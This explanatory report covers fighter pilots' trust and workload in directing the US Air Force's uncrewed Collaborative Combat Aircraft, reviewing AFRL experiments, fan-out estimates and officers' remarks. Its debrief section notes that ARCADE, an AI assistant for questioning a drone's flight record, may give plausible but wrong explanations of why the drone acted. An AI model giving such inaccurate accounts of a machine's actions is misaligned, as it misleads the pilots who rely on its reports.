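# Pilot Trust and Human-Machine Teaming in the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program

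## The aircraft, the pilot's role and the terms of the research

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies itself and carries out tasks from a human, usually a fighter pilot in a nearby aircraft. The US Air Force is buying CCAs to accompany its crewed fighters on strike, reconnaissance and radar-jamming missions. The service uses the broader term autonomous collaborative platforms for any uncrewed aircraft that work with crewed ones. The arrangement between pilot and aircraft is called human-machine teaming, which means that people and autonomous machines divide a task and have to coordinate while they do it.

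The arrangement depends heavily on how much the pilot, who is also flying a fighter, trusts the uncrewed aircraft. The pilot may spend the fight watching it if they doubt it, or miss its mistakes if they trust it too readily.

### Who does what in the air

A fighter pilot directs a CCA by picking a task on a cockpit display, which the Air Force calls the pilot vehicle interface and which has so far usually been a tablet. A data link sends the order to the CCA, and the pilot never flies it by stick and throttle. Flying a drone remotely is a different job. On the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a pilot and a sensor operator sit at a ground station and give one aircraft their full attention.

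Two layers of software then take over. "Flight autonomy" keeps the jet stable and safe, while "mission autonomy" handles the tactics, which a human pilot would normally bring. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, explained this split in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a February panel held by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA). Another panelist, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, called the mission software "the pilot in the seat" and compared its present state to a student's, since it has to show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before anyone gives it harder work.

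An example patrol shows the division of labor. Its orders come from a real test in which an older General Atomics drone stood in for the CCA. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes that test. The other details of the patrol are illustrative.

1. Before takeoff, planners load the limits of the mission, such as the block of altitudes the CCA must stay inside.
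2. The F-22 pilot marks an area on the tablet and orders a combat air patrol there. The mission autonomy works out the route and the turns, the flight autonomy moves the control surfaces, and a message comes back to the tablet to confirm the order.
3. The pilot shifts a waypoint. The software recalculates the route.
4. A threat appears, and the pilot orders the aircraft to engage it. The software maneuvers the jet into position. (In the test the threat was a simulation. With a live missile, US policy on human judgment over the use of force would also apply here.)

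The pilot has made three decisions and flown none of the CCA's maneuvers, but has also had to check whether the aircraft was carrying out the order as intended. That checking raises questions of trust and workload.

It is also unclear exactly what the pilot is trusting. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe, so two aircraft that look identical may behave differently in the air. Helfrich told the panel that a CCA had just switched from one company's mission autonomy to another's mid-flight. Jensen also expected control of a CCA to pass among "potentially dozens of different people" over a single day's flying.

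### The state of the program

The program has left the prototype stage. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force announced production orders for two designs, General Atomics's FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (the prototypes carry an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a plan for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The service has since raised its near-term goal to at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in September in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. CCAs should enter service around the end of the decade with F-22 pilots as their first airborne controllers, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, though how many aircraft each pilot will direct remains unclear.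 Three companies are competing to supply the mission software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. In the program's one public setback so far, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. That type's test flights paused for about six weeks and resumed after a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

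An F-22 pilot first directed a real CCA in flight in early October 2026, and directed only one (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Research published before then on fighter pilots directing these aircraft must therefore rest on simulators, stand-in drones, or other kinds of automation.

### Who studies the teaming, and what they can publish

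The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is the service's own science organization. Its psychologists work mostly in the 711th Human Performance Wing at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, which has a branch for "collaborative interfaces and teaming." *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) lists that branch's projects, including control of drones from a fighter and pilots' trust in a system that stops jets from hitting the ground. AFRL's basic-research office also pays for outside work through a portfolio called Trust and Influence. The laboratory has a stake in the result, since its Skyborg program developed early autonomy for such aircraft, and Helfrich told the AFA panel that without AFRL there would be no CCA.

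AFRL scientists publish in journals once officials have cleared the work for release, but the public record has gaps. For the ground-collision study, Lyons's team sampled about 500 F-16 pilots and, at the request of Air Combat Command, about 70 F-22 pilots. Lyons's public slides give only the F-16 results. The omission matters because F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs.

The Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), a squadron-sized unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, has the most direct experience with CCAs. It works out how best to use them and writes their first tactics while the aircraft are still in development. Jensen, who commanded the unit at the time of the panel and came from remotely piloted aircraft, recalled starting it with one colleague, an F-35 pilot. In a spring 2026 exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, members of the unit ran every YFQ-44A sortie themselves, with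 no engineer or test pilot at the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The EOU writes for other airmen, and detailed fighter tactics are normally secret, so the public gets at most press releases and remarks on panels. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that when four CCAs flew to Florida in December 2026 for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, the Air Force confirmed that they had left but withheld further details of the trip for operational security.

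University researchers, by contrast, can usually publish unclassified basic research in full, including the methods, but few of them have access to fighter pilots, let alone a CCA. Their participants are often students or people recruited online, who do a simplified task on a screen. Some of the best-placed academics write with AFRL. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), for instance, has contributors from AFRL, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh.

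Contractors own the simulators, much of the software and the flight data, and they mainly release news of success. In November 2025, General Atomics announced that an F-22 pilot had controlled one of its MQ-20 drones from the cockpit, in a demonstration that the companies paid for themselves (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*). Such an announcement is decent evidence that the radios and the tablet worked, but weak evidence about the pilot's state of mind. Contractors also don't fully control what they may say about a military program. When asked about the Emerald Flag trip, General Atomics declined to comment and Anduril referred reporters to the Air Force.

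### Trust, reliance, calibrated trust and workload

**Trust** is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when they can't be certain it will work and would lose something if it failed. A pilot trusts a CCA if they are willing to let it guard the side from which an enemy missile could come. Lyons and Sycara's group contrast an autonomous wingman with an autopilot, which a pilot sets much as one might choose a floor in an elevator. The autopilot's function is rigid and easy to verify, whereas the pilot has to give up control to the wingman and believe that it will help when needed. The group expects a pilot who accepts the autopilot "without a qualm" to recoil from the wingman.

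**Reliance** is what the person does with the machine, regardless of how they feel about it. A pilot relies on the CCA when they accept its proposed route and go back to the radar without opening the map.

**Calibrated trust** is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Suppose a CCA correctly identifies 95 percent of radar contacts on an ordinary day and 60 percent under heavy jamming. A pilot who expects 95 percent in both conditions is well calibrated on the ordinary day but overestimates the machine by 35 percentage points under jamming. A pilot who starts double-checking when the jamming begins trusts the aircraft less and is better calibrated. When officials speak of "building" trust, they can obscure the fact that more trust is sometimes worse.

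**Workload** is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Approving a new waypoint on a tablet takes almost no effort during a quiet transit, but it may be more than the pilot can manage while turning hard to escape a missile.

Trust and reliance differ most often when workload is high. Suppose a pilot has twice seen a CCA lose track of its targets in training and does not believe it has improved. Four contacts appear at once, and the pilot is prompted to let the CCA follow two of them. With no time to check its tracks, the pilot accepts. Anyone counting acceptances would record this as trust, although the pilot distrusts the aircraft and accepted only for lack of a better option. On the flight home, another pilot trusts the CCA but relies on it very little. This pilot is quite sure it will hold its altitude but still opens its status page every few minutes, perhaps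 because squadron rules require it or because checking takes little effort and a collision would be serious.

Real data show similar gaps. In the first year of the ground-collision study, Lyons found that trust among F-16 pilots was moderate at best and that some units flew with the system switched off. If unit policy determines whether the system is on, its use is weak evidence of any one pilot's opinion. Lyons and Sycara's group cite an experiment on software that proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see why the software wanted the change, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. One plausible explanation is that participants who knew the reasons judged each proposal on its merits and relied less on their general attitude toward the machine.

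### How researchers measure them

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. A common one, published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, has twelve statements about qualities such as a system's dependability, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Questionnaires are the only fairly direct way to learn what someone feels. But pilots answer after the flight, when a good ending may have changed how they remember a bad minute, and one score has to cover everything the aircraft did. Officers may also hesitate to give low ratings to a program that their commanders praise in public.

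The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at a NASA research center in the 1980s. A person rates a task just finished on six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version the person also goes through all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the score is

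(weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₆ × rating₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, which can change the score considerably. Suppose a pilot rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 65, poor performance 40, frustration 25 and physical demand 20. The plain average is 50. If the scales win 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons in that order, the weighted score is about 65. Readers comparing two studies need to know which version each team used. Both versions describe the task as a whole, so a forty-minute sortie with ten seconds of overwhelming workload can still get a moderate score.

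Behavior is the natural measure of reliance. A simulator can log how often a pilot accepts the software's suggestions, overrides them or opens a status page, and how long each response takes, but it can't log the pilot's reasons. Helfrich told the AFA panel that pilots trying out the CCA display first wanted to see and control everything, and later asked for less. Helfrich attributed this to growing trust, which may well be right. But in the same account, the change was especially marked when the pilots took on more demanding tasks, and busy people also look at less because they have no attention to spare. Separating the two explanations would require a trust questionnaire and a workload measure from the same sessions.

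Eye trackers record where a pilot looks, for how long and how often, without interrupting the flying. Researchers often treat frequent glances at the machine as a sign of low trust, but a pilot may glance often because the display is confusing or because a rule requires monitoring. A pilot can also look at a warning without taking it in.

Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, and the time between beats tends to vary less, so a chest sensor can track workload second by second, while a questionnaire gives one figure at the end. But in a real fighter, the heart also responds to hard turns, heat and fear, which can mask the effect of a difficult decision. A ground simulator removes most of these, along with much of the danger that makes the decision hard. Heart rate is a poor measure of trust because a fast pulse does not show whether the pilot is worried about the CCA or the enemy.

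Calibrated trust is the hardest of the four to measure, because it requires comparing how well the pilot expects the machine to perform with how well it actually performs in the same conditions. In a simulator, the experimenter can set the machine's actual performance in advance. For a CCA in service, someone would have to measure it for each task and each kind of weather or jamming, and again whenever the software changed. Jensen hopes that a pilot will one day report a fault after a flight and find new software loaded the next morning, but the pilot's expectations would still be based on the old version.

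## What makes pilots trust an uncrewed wingman

AFRL's psychologists studied fighter pilots' trust in automation for years before the Air Force had a CCA. They began with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. Pilots can switch it off, so it saves lives only if they accept it.

### Trust in the ground-collision system

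For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base who knew the system, Auto-GCAS, well. The pilots cared most that it didn't activate when they didn't need it. A needless activation is more disruptive than a needless warning light because it pulls the jet out of whatever the pilot was doing.

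The system's engineers dealt with this by measuring the pilots' limits. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. This gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer resent an automatic pull-up and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

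The test pilots gave other reasons for their trust. They had seen the system work in testing, where it approached its design goal of preventing 98 percent of such crashes. Two chevrons on the head-up display moved together as an activation approached, so it never surprised them. The maneuver, a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, was the one they would have flown themselves. But Lyons and colleagues also cautioned that because the chevrons show how much room is left above the ground, some pilots might be tempted to use all of it.

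These interviews were with a small group who had helped test the system. The F-16 pilots in AFRL's later fieldwork were less trusting. The test pilots' direct experience may explain the difference, but people also tend to think well of a system they helped develop.

The method is also hard to apply to a CCA. Auto-GCAS does one thing, and a pilot can show an engineer on a test flight exactly when the system should act, but no comparable flight could establish when a wingman should break off an attack.

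### What pilots expected to distrust in a wingman

In the 2010s, several years before the CCA program, researchers asked 166 operational fighter pilots, 131 from F-16 units and 35 from F-22 units, about an autonomous wingman. The pilots read a description of an aircraft that would fly itself and take high-level orders from the flight lead, which is close to what the Air Force is now buying. They were then asked what the biggest barrier to trusting the aircraft would be.

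The F-16 and F-22 pilots both named the extra workload as their first concern. The F-16 pilots' other main concerns were reliability and the lack of a human decision maker in the aircraft. The F-22 pilots also worried about the lack of a human, and doubted that the machine could adapt to unplanned circumstances. Some pilots feared that an enemy might hack the wingman or that it might fly into them, and some asked who would be accountable for its actions. The pilots also saw benefits, such as sending it against the most dangerous targets or using it to jam missile batteries.

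The same pilots had different concerns about a proposed system for preventing mid-air collisions. They mainly feared that it would interfere with their flying, for example by stopping them from getting close enough to another jet to inspect it for battle damage. With the wingman, they worried about its judgment and about having to supervise it. A better reliability record would therefore remove only some of their objections.

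The F-22 answers matter most for the CCA program, but they came from only two units. The pilots were responding to a written description near the end of a 20-to-30-minute conversation that was mostly about ground-collision systems. The question also assumed that a barrier existed, so the answers don't show how many pilots would have refused to fly with the wingman.

After the interviews, an expert showed many of the pilots a video of the mid-air system working in a high-speed close pass. The researchers reported, as an anecdote, that trust rose almost at once. The video showed the system working once, in a test that its developers had chosen to show. The researchers warned that videos can produce too much trust in people with little experience of a system.

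### When one aircraft in four fails

When a pilot directs several CCAs, one can fail while the others work, a problem that Auto-GCAS never posed. If that failure makes the pilot lose trust in the whole group, psychologists call it a pull-down effect. Earlier laboratory experiments had found this effect, but not with military pilots doing a military task.

Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues, from AFRL and two contractors, ran that test in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024). Dolan (2024) described the experiment and interviewed Lyons in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six trials in a realistic cockpit simulator. In every trial the pilot monitored four CCAs, reported any odd behavior and picked one of the four to strike a ground target. One CCA made errors in four of the trials, and none did in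 the other two. Each pilot therefore made 24 observations of a CCA, 4 of which (17 percent) were of a faulty aircraft.

Trust fell for the faulty aircraft but not significantly for the others. Workload likewise rose only for the faulty aircraft. The team had also given CCAs within some groups different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether pilots would be less inclined to blame a mixed group for one member's failure. This made no detectable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the result was a surprise, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using.

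Pilots also reported lower workload with aircraft they trusted more. The aircraft's errors could explain both ratings, since pilots trust an aircraft less when it makes errors and also have to give it more attention, so the correlation doesn't show that trust itself reduces workload.

The main finding is good news for the Air Force, but a sample of 13 can easily miss a real effect. If one faulty CCA lowered trust in its neighbors by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale, and this change had a standard deviation of one point between pilots, a simple before-and-after comparison of 13 pilots would miss the drop about six times in ten. The drop would have to be about 0.85 points for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Lyons and Mator's team had several ratings from each pilot, which helps somewhat, but they could still have missed a moderate pull-down effect.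 Lyons stressed to Dolan that this was one small study and needed replication.

The procedure also made it easier for pilots to judge each aircraft separately. Whenever a pilot missed an error, an experimenter pointed it out, so every pilot knew which CCA had failed and could infer that the other three were fine. In combat, nobody will point out errors, and a pilot may notice only that a target has gone untracked, without knowing which aircraft lost it or whether the data link was at fault. Distrust probably spreads more easily from one aircraft to the others when pilots can't tell what failed.

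Sometimes one aircraft's error should lower a pilot's trust in the whole group. Four CCAs of one type may run the same mission software, so a flaw in that software would affect all four. The Air Force reasonably paused flights of the whole type after the YFQ-42A crash. A pilot who sees one CCA misread a radar contact and trusts the identical aircraft as much as before may be trusting them too much, unless the cause was specific to the first aircraft, such as a damaged sensor. The experiment suggests that fighter pilots can judge aircraft one by one, but in service they will also need to know when they should.

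No team appears to have repeated the experiment with fighter pilots since, but related work gives more reason to expect some spillover. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones on their way to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared drone reliability of 60 and 90 percent, and false alarms with missed events. A low-reliability drone made people trust a perfectly reliable one less and use it less. The study is a master's thesis, and a drone that errs four times in ten gives people many errors to react to. It is still relevant because participants had to manage several tasks at once. Lyons described the pull-down effect to Dolan as a product of mental shortcuts, and people rely on shortcuts more when they are busy.

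Averages may also hide large differences between people. Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang measured how each participant's trust in one machine teammate changed when another was present, in a study summarized in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026). Some participants let their opinion of one machine spill over to the other, some judged the two separately, and some exaggerated the contrast between them. Spillover was more common than contrast. If fighter pilots vary as much, a squadron will include people who lose trust in all four aircraft after one error, and a sample of 13 is too small to estimate how many.

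Spillover can also be limited to gains in trust. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026) paired a humanoid robot that gave advice on a drawing with a robotic arm that drew it. Good advice raised trust in both machines, while bad advice left trust in the arm unchanged. Drawing is very different from air combat, but a CCA pilot's tablet may likewise recommend a task that the aircraft then carries out. Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied trust in such recommendations for the training company CAE in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*.

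### What aviators say builds trust

Military aviators mostly say in public that trust comes from repetition. At the February 2026 AFA panel, Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, called it a matter of "sets and reps" and said that no single event would produce it. He therefore wanted to involve operational airmen early, so that the service would not field the aircraft first and try to develop trust afterward. Jensen agreed that trust comes from seeing a machine do what you expected "over and over again." Jensen added that trust can't be limited to the pilot giving the orders, because everyone in a strike package of 150 aircraft has to believe that the CCAs will stay in their assigned airspace.

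These were largely expectations. The EOU did not yet have CCAs of its own, and the F-22 demonstration the panel discussed had used a stand-in drone. Helfrich did report that contractors' flights with the mission software had gone as the simulations predicted, though the team was still learning to account for wind. The growing comfort he described among pilots came from the simulator, where they had watched the software do a task "hundreds of times."

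It is possible to estimate how much confidence repetition justifies. If a CCA performs a task *n* times without failing, and the trials are independent and resemble real use, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record (at 95 percent confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. After ten it is about 26 percent, so a pilot who has flown ten good sorties with a CCA may trust it on rather thin evidence. Simulators make 300 runs practical, but those runs are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulation matches the air, the enemy and the radio links of a real fight.

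At a naval aviation symposium in 2025, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, an F/A-18 pilot and tactics instructor, made a related case for live flying. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports that Jbeily compared trust in a drone to the trust aviators place in someone who wears a pilot's wings. They expect the wearer to have been through standard training and to behave predictably. Jbeily accepted that much of the training would be simulated, partly because a CCA might be hundreds of miles from the pilot directing it, but insisted on "some element of live flight." Jbeily's model was the Navy's practice of having aviators fire real missiles on a test range before they have to in war.

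Jbeily also spoke before the Navy had decided what kind of CCA it wanted. The argument is plausible, but distance complicates it, because a pilot who never sees the aircraft experiences it through a tablet both in the simulator and in the air. Live flight would add the most when it exposed the pilot to things the simulation left out, such as a dropped link or an unexpected turn. A season of smooth live sorties might raise pilots' trust without matching it more closely to what the aircraft can do.

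The Air Force's first large test of this kind is Emerald Flag, a Florida exercise focused on networks and command links. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, discussed it at an AFA conference in September 2026, according to Trevithick and Altman. Bartlett described a small event, the first in which CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission. Bartlett expected it to provide "intangibles like trust in the CCA," and expected those lessons to be as valuable as learning whether the radio and the "target" button worked. Members of Bartlett's unit had already operated CCAs, but this was a forecast about an exercise still three months away.

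Two CCAs of each type left Nevada for the exercise in early December. As of December 6, no results or comments from participating pilots appear to be public.

All of these officers spoke before F-22 pilots began directing real CCAs in October 2026. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) describes one of those flights, which involved an FQ-44. Other fighter pilots had already directed related aircraft. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes a training exercise in which an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones. Trust ratings from pilots with this experience would be the most informative, but the Air Force has not published any.

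Bartlett and the officers on the AFA panel work on the program they were discussing. They know far more about the aircraft than outsiders do, but an officer with serious doubts would be unlikely to air them on a conference stage. The agreement among the speakers is therefore weak evidence of what squadron pilots think.

### Debriefing a machine

Jbeily and Jensen both want to question a CCA after a flight as they would a human wingman. In a fighter debrief, the crews reconstruct the mission and look for the cause of each mistake. Jensen described repeatedly asking a wingman "why" until it is clear whether the error was in perception, decision or execution.

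Debriefing could improve calibration, because the reason for a failure tells a pilot where else to expect it. If a CCA turns for home in the middle of an attack, the pilot may conclude that it is unreliable. The data might then show that it lost its link for twenty seconds and followed a rule loaded before takeoff. The pilot should now expect the same thing wherever jamming is heavy, but has no new reason to doubt the aircraft elsewhere. Debriefing can also lower trust. If a CCA hit the right target after switching back and forth between two, the pilot would see only a success until someone looked at the data.

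In interviews for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, 14 US Air Force pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine teammate. While it was learning, they might continue to trust it even if it behaved unethically. Once it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it for such behavior. They would then want an explanation of how the machine had processed the situation, though they worried about whether they could understand it. Patience with a learning machine also carries a risk, because a pilot who blames every error on immaturity may keep trusting software that isn't improving.

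At first, only engineers could debrief the mission software, by searching through its code and results. Jensen told the AFA audience that this would never work in a pilot's debrief. The EOU turned to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, which has built ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). ARCADE takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots question it through an AI assistant. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, said the aim was to let pilots query the data as though the CCA's own pilot "was sitting in the debrief room." The laboratory delivered a prototype to the EOU in early July for airmen to try.

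A human wingman who explains a decision at least made that decision, whereas ARCADE is separate from the software that flew the mission and has to reconstruct the reason from whatever that software recorded. Helfrich told the panel that his team was still working out which commands and parts of the logic it could extract for debriefing. Where the record is incomplete, a language model may give a plausible but wrong explanation. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledged that hallucination and bias affect ARCADE, and that commercial models don't use the language of Air Force pilots. He said the team had made progress on these problems, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave no error rates.

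A false explanation could be worse for a pilot than no explanation. If ARCADE attributed a failure to a lost link when the real cause was a misidentified target, the pilot would go into the next mission wary of jamming and too confident about target identification. Groll noted that pilots can check the raw data, which could reveal such mistakes. But dozens of questions may come up in one debrief, and ARCADE is meant to save pilots the time that checking takes.

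## Workload and the controls for directing several aircraft

Each additional CCA brings more weapons or sensors, but also gives the pilot another aircraft to check. Starting in 2022, Air Force leaders suggested two to five CCAs per crewed fighter, and two was the most likely plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Trevithick notes that past proposals ranged from 3:1 to 8:1. The official figure was classified as of January 2025.

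### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once the **fan-out**. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can stay active without help and how long each interaction with it takes. A common version of the formula, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) applies to military swarms, is equivalent to

FO = NT/IT + 1.

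NT, the neglect time, is how long the operator can ignore a machine before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT is the interaction time.

Suppose a CCA can go 50 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 10 seconds. After dealing with the first aircraft, the pilot has 50 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for five others. The fan-out is 50/10 + 1, or six aircraft.

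In this example, the pilot spends all 60 seconds of each minute on the CCAs. Someone at a desk might manage that for a while, but a fighter pilot also has to fly the jet, read the radar and answer the radio. If those tasks take half the pilot's time, the remaining 30 seconds of each minute are enough for three CCAs.

The formula also assumes that the aircraft need attention one after another. If six CCAs each need the pilot for 10 seconds a minute, at random moments, two or more will need the pilot at once about 26 percent of the time. With three CCAs, the figure is about 7 percent. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that one person overseeing ten robots would be busy only 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but acknowledges that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive together. In combat, a single missile launch could create work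 for every aircraft in the group at once, including the pilot's own, so the moments aren't random.

Before giving an order, the pilot also has to work out where the CCA is and what has changed since they last looked. If that takes five seconds, each interaction lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out falls from six to about four, even for someone who isn't also flying a jet. For a pilot who can spare only half their time, it falls to two. The delay can matter even in highly automated systems. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, examined one that needed the operator only for exceptions. The time operators took to regain awareness of the situation cut their estimated capacity by 36 percent.

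### Why high autonomy strains the formula

As better autonomy lengthens the neglect time, the formula soon gives unrealistically high answers. A CCA that could go 10 minutes between 10-second interactions would have a fan-out of 61, but no fighter pilot could keep track of 61 jets.

Neglect time, or how long an aircraft can go without the pilot's attention, isn't fixed. A CCA on a quiet patrol may need nothing for ten minutes and then three decisions in one minute when an enemy appears. Neglect time also depends on the pilot, since someone who doubts the aircraft will check it long before it needs help. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, therefore separates the robot's capability from the human's behavior. It found that older models, which combine the two, predict too many machines per person. So a more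 reliable CCA won't free much of a pilot's time until the pilot is willing to leave it alone.

With enough autonomy, the number of aircraft may have little effect on workload. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which pilots from the delivery-drone company Wing supervised simulated flights for an hour at a time. The researchers aimed to have 25 to 30 drones in the air in some sessions and 80 to 100 in others. They also added passing crewed aircraft and bad weather. Body-worn sensors showed no significant difference in overall workload between the conditions.

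Adams and colleagues say that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong for a study with data from six pilots in its busiest condition, and the theory may still hold for less capable drones. Wing's drones can respond to many unexpected events without human help, and the pilots were supposed to pause operations when the weather turned bad, which a fighter pilot can't do in the middle of an attack.

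### A simulated fight with three uncrewed aircraft

AFRL's Autonomy for Air Combat Missions study (ATACM) came much closer to a CCA pilot's job. It predates the CCA program, and its technical report appeared in 2017. Nine experienced former military pilots each flew a simulated fighter and commanded three uncrewed aircraft against four opponents. Each pilot flew four engagements and had ten minutes in each to destroy the opponents before a friendly bomber came within their reach.

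The workload figures come from a computer model that Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues built from video of those sessions (*Reshaping Airpower*, 2020). They scored each task, such as scanning the sky or ordering an attack, for its demands on the pilot's senses, thinking and movement. The model then added the scores of all tasks under way at each moment. A total above 60 meant the pilot had more to do than they could handle effectively.

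The modeled pilot's average workload was 42.3 with the three uncrewed aircraft and 33.8 without them, an increase of about 25 percent. In a sample run, total workload briefly passed 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in while the pilot was doing other work. The pilot commanded the aircraft by voice, so radio calls competed with those orders for the pilot's hearing and speech. Andrews and colleagues judged the workload manageable if someone else could take over some of the communications.

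The model also predicted that an average of 1.58 of the four opponents would survive against a pilot with uncrewed aircraft, compared with 3.78 against a pilot fighting alone. But this difference mostly reflects the advantage of having four aircraft instead of one. A comparison with a pilot and three human wingmen would have been a better test of whether CCAs are worth the extra work.

Andrews (2020) gives a longer account in *Human Performance Modeling*, using the model to compare three kinds of order. The times below are for getting an aircraft to do the same job with each kind. If the pilot has to steer the aircraft, the job takes several orders.

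| Kind of order | Example | Time to command | Average workload | Opponents surviving, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | "Turn left 45 degrees" | 40 s | 43.22 | 2.47 |
| Directed engagement | "Intercept target 1" | 10 s | 42.73 | 1.78 |
| Battle management | "Attack target 1" | 5 s | 42.15 | 1.42 |

Moving from steering to battle management cut the time spent on commands by almost 90 percent but average workload by only about 2 percent, probably because the pilot still had to supervise the aircraft, and the model assigned supervising about as much workload as commanding. Higher-level orders helped mainly by getting the aircraft into the fight sooner. Workload fell much further, to 19.8, when the pilot kept their own fighter out of the engagement and only directed the others. Part of that drop occurred because Andrews removed the pilot's own combat tasks from the model.

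The real workload of such a fight would probably be higher, because the model left out instrument checks, the strain of hard turns and anything unexpected, such as a malfunction. In AFRL's later pull-down experiment, a faulty CCA did raise workload. The nine pilots also filled in NASA-TLX questionnaires, but Andrews did not analyze them because the pilots had flown under only one condition, so there were no other ratings to compare. The figures are therefore estimates of what the tasks demanded, which may differ from the workload the pilots felt.

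### Dividing attention

If supervising takes as much effort as commanding, it would help pilots to know when they can safely look away. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) examines this problem in a pilot's own jet, with autopilots that can fly combat maneuvers while the pilot does something else. Smith is at Edwards Air Force Base and Schnell is at the University of Iowa. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for part of the work.

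Participants took part in live air combat maneuvers under simulated autopilot control while doing other combat tasks, with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention. The researchers tracked their gaze and head position and measured workload, trust and task performance. With the system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

This is encouraging because the participants were in real flight, where motion and physical strain compete for attention. But they monitored only one autopilot, in their own aircraft, and could feel what it was doing. A CCA pilot might have to monitor several aircraft, all out of sight. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the participants had trusted the autopilot less than its performance justified.

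### Two generals on workload

Senior officers have given very different impressions of how hard it will be to direct several aircraft. In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said the service had expected pilots to handle only a few CCAs per fighter but was finding in tests and simulations that they could handle more. Kunkel added that this took only "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in," because the service had reduced pilots' workload.

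In December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that operators in general already faced "a massive cognitive load." On CCAs, Cropsey warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." Cropsey said that choosing where to point and what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive for the pilot.

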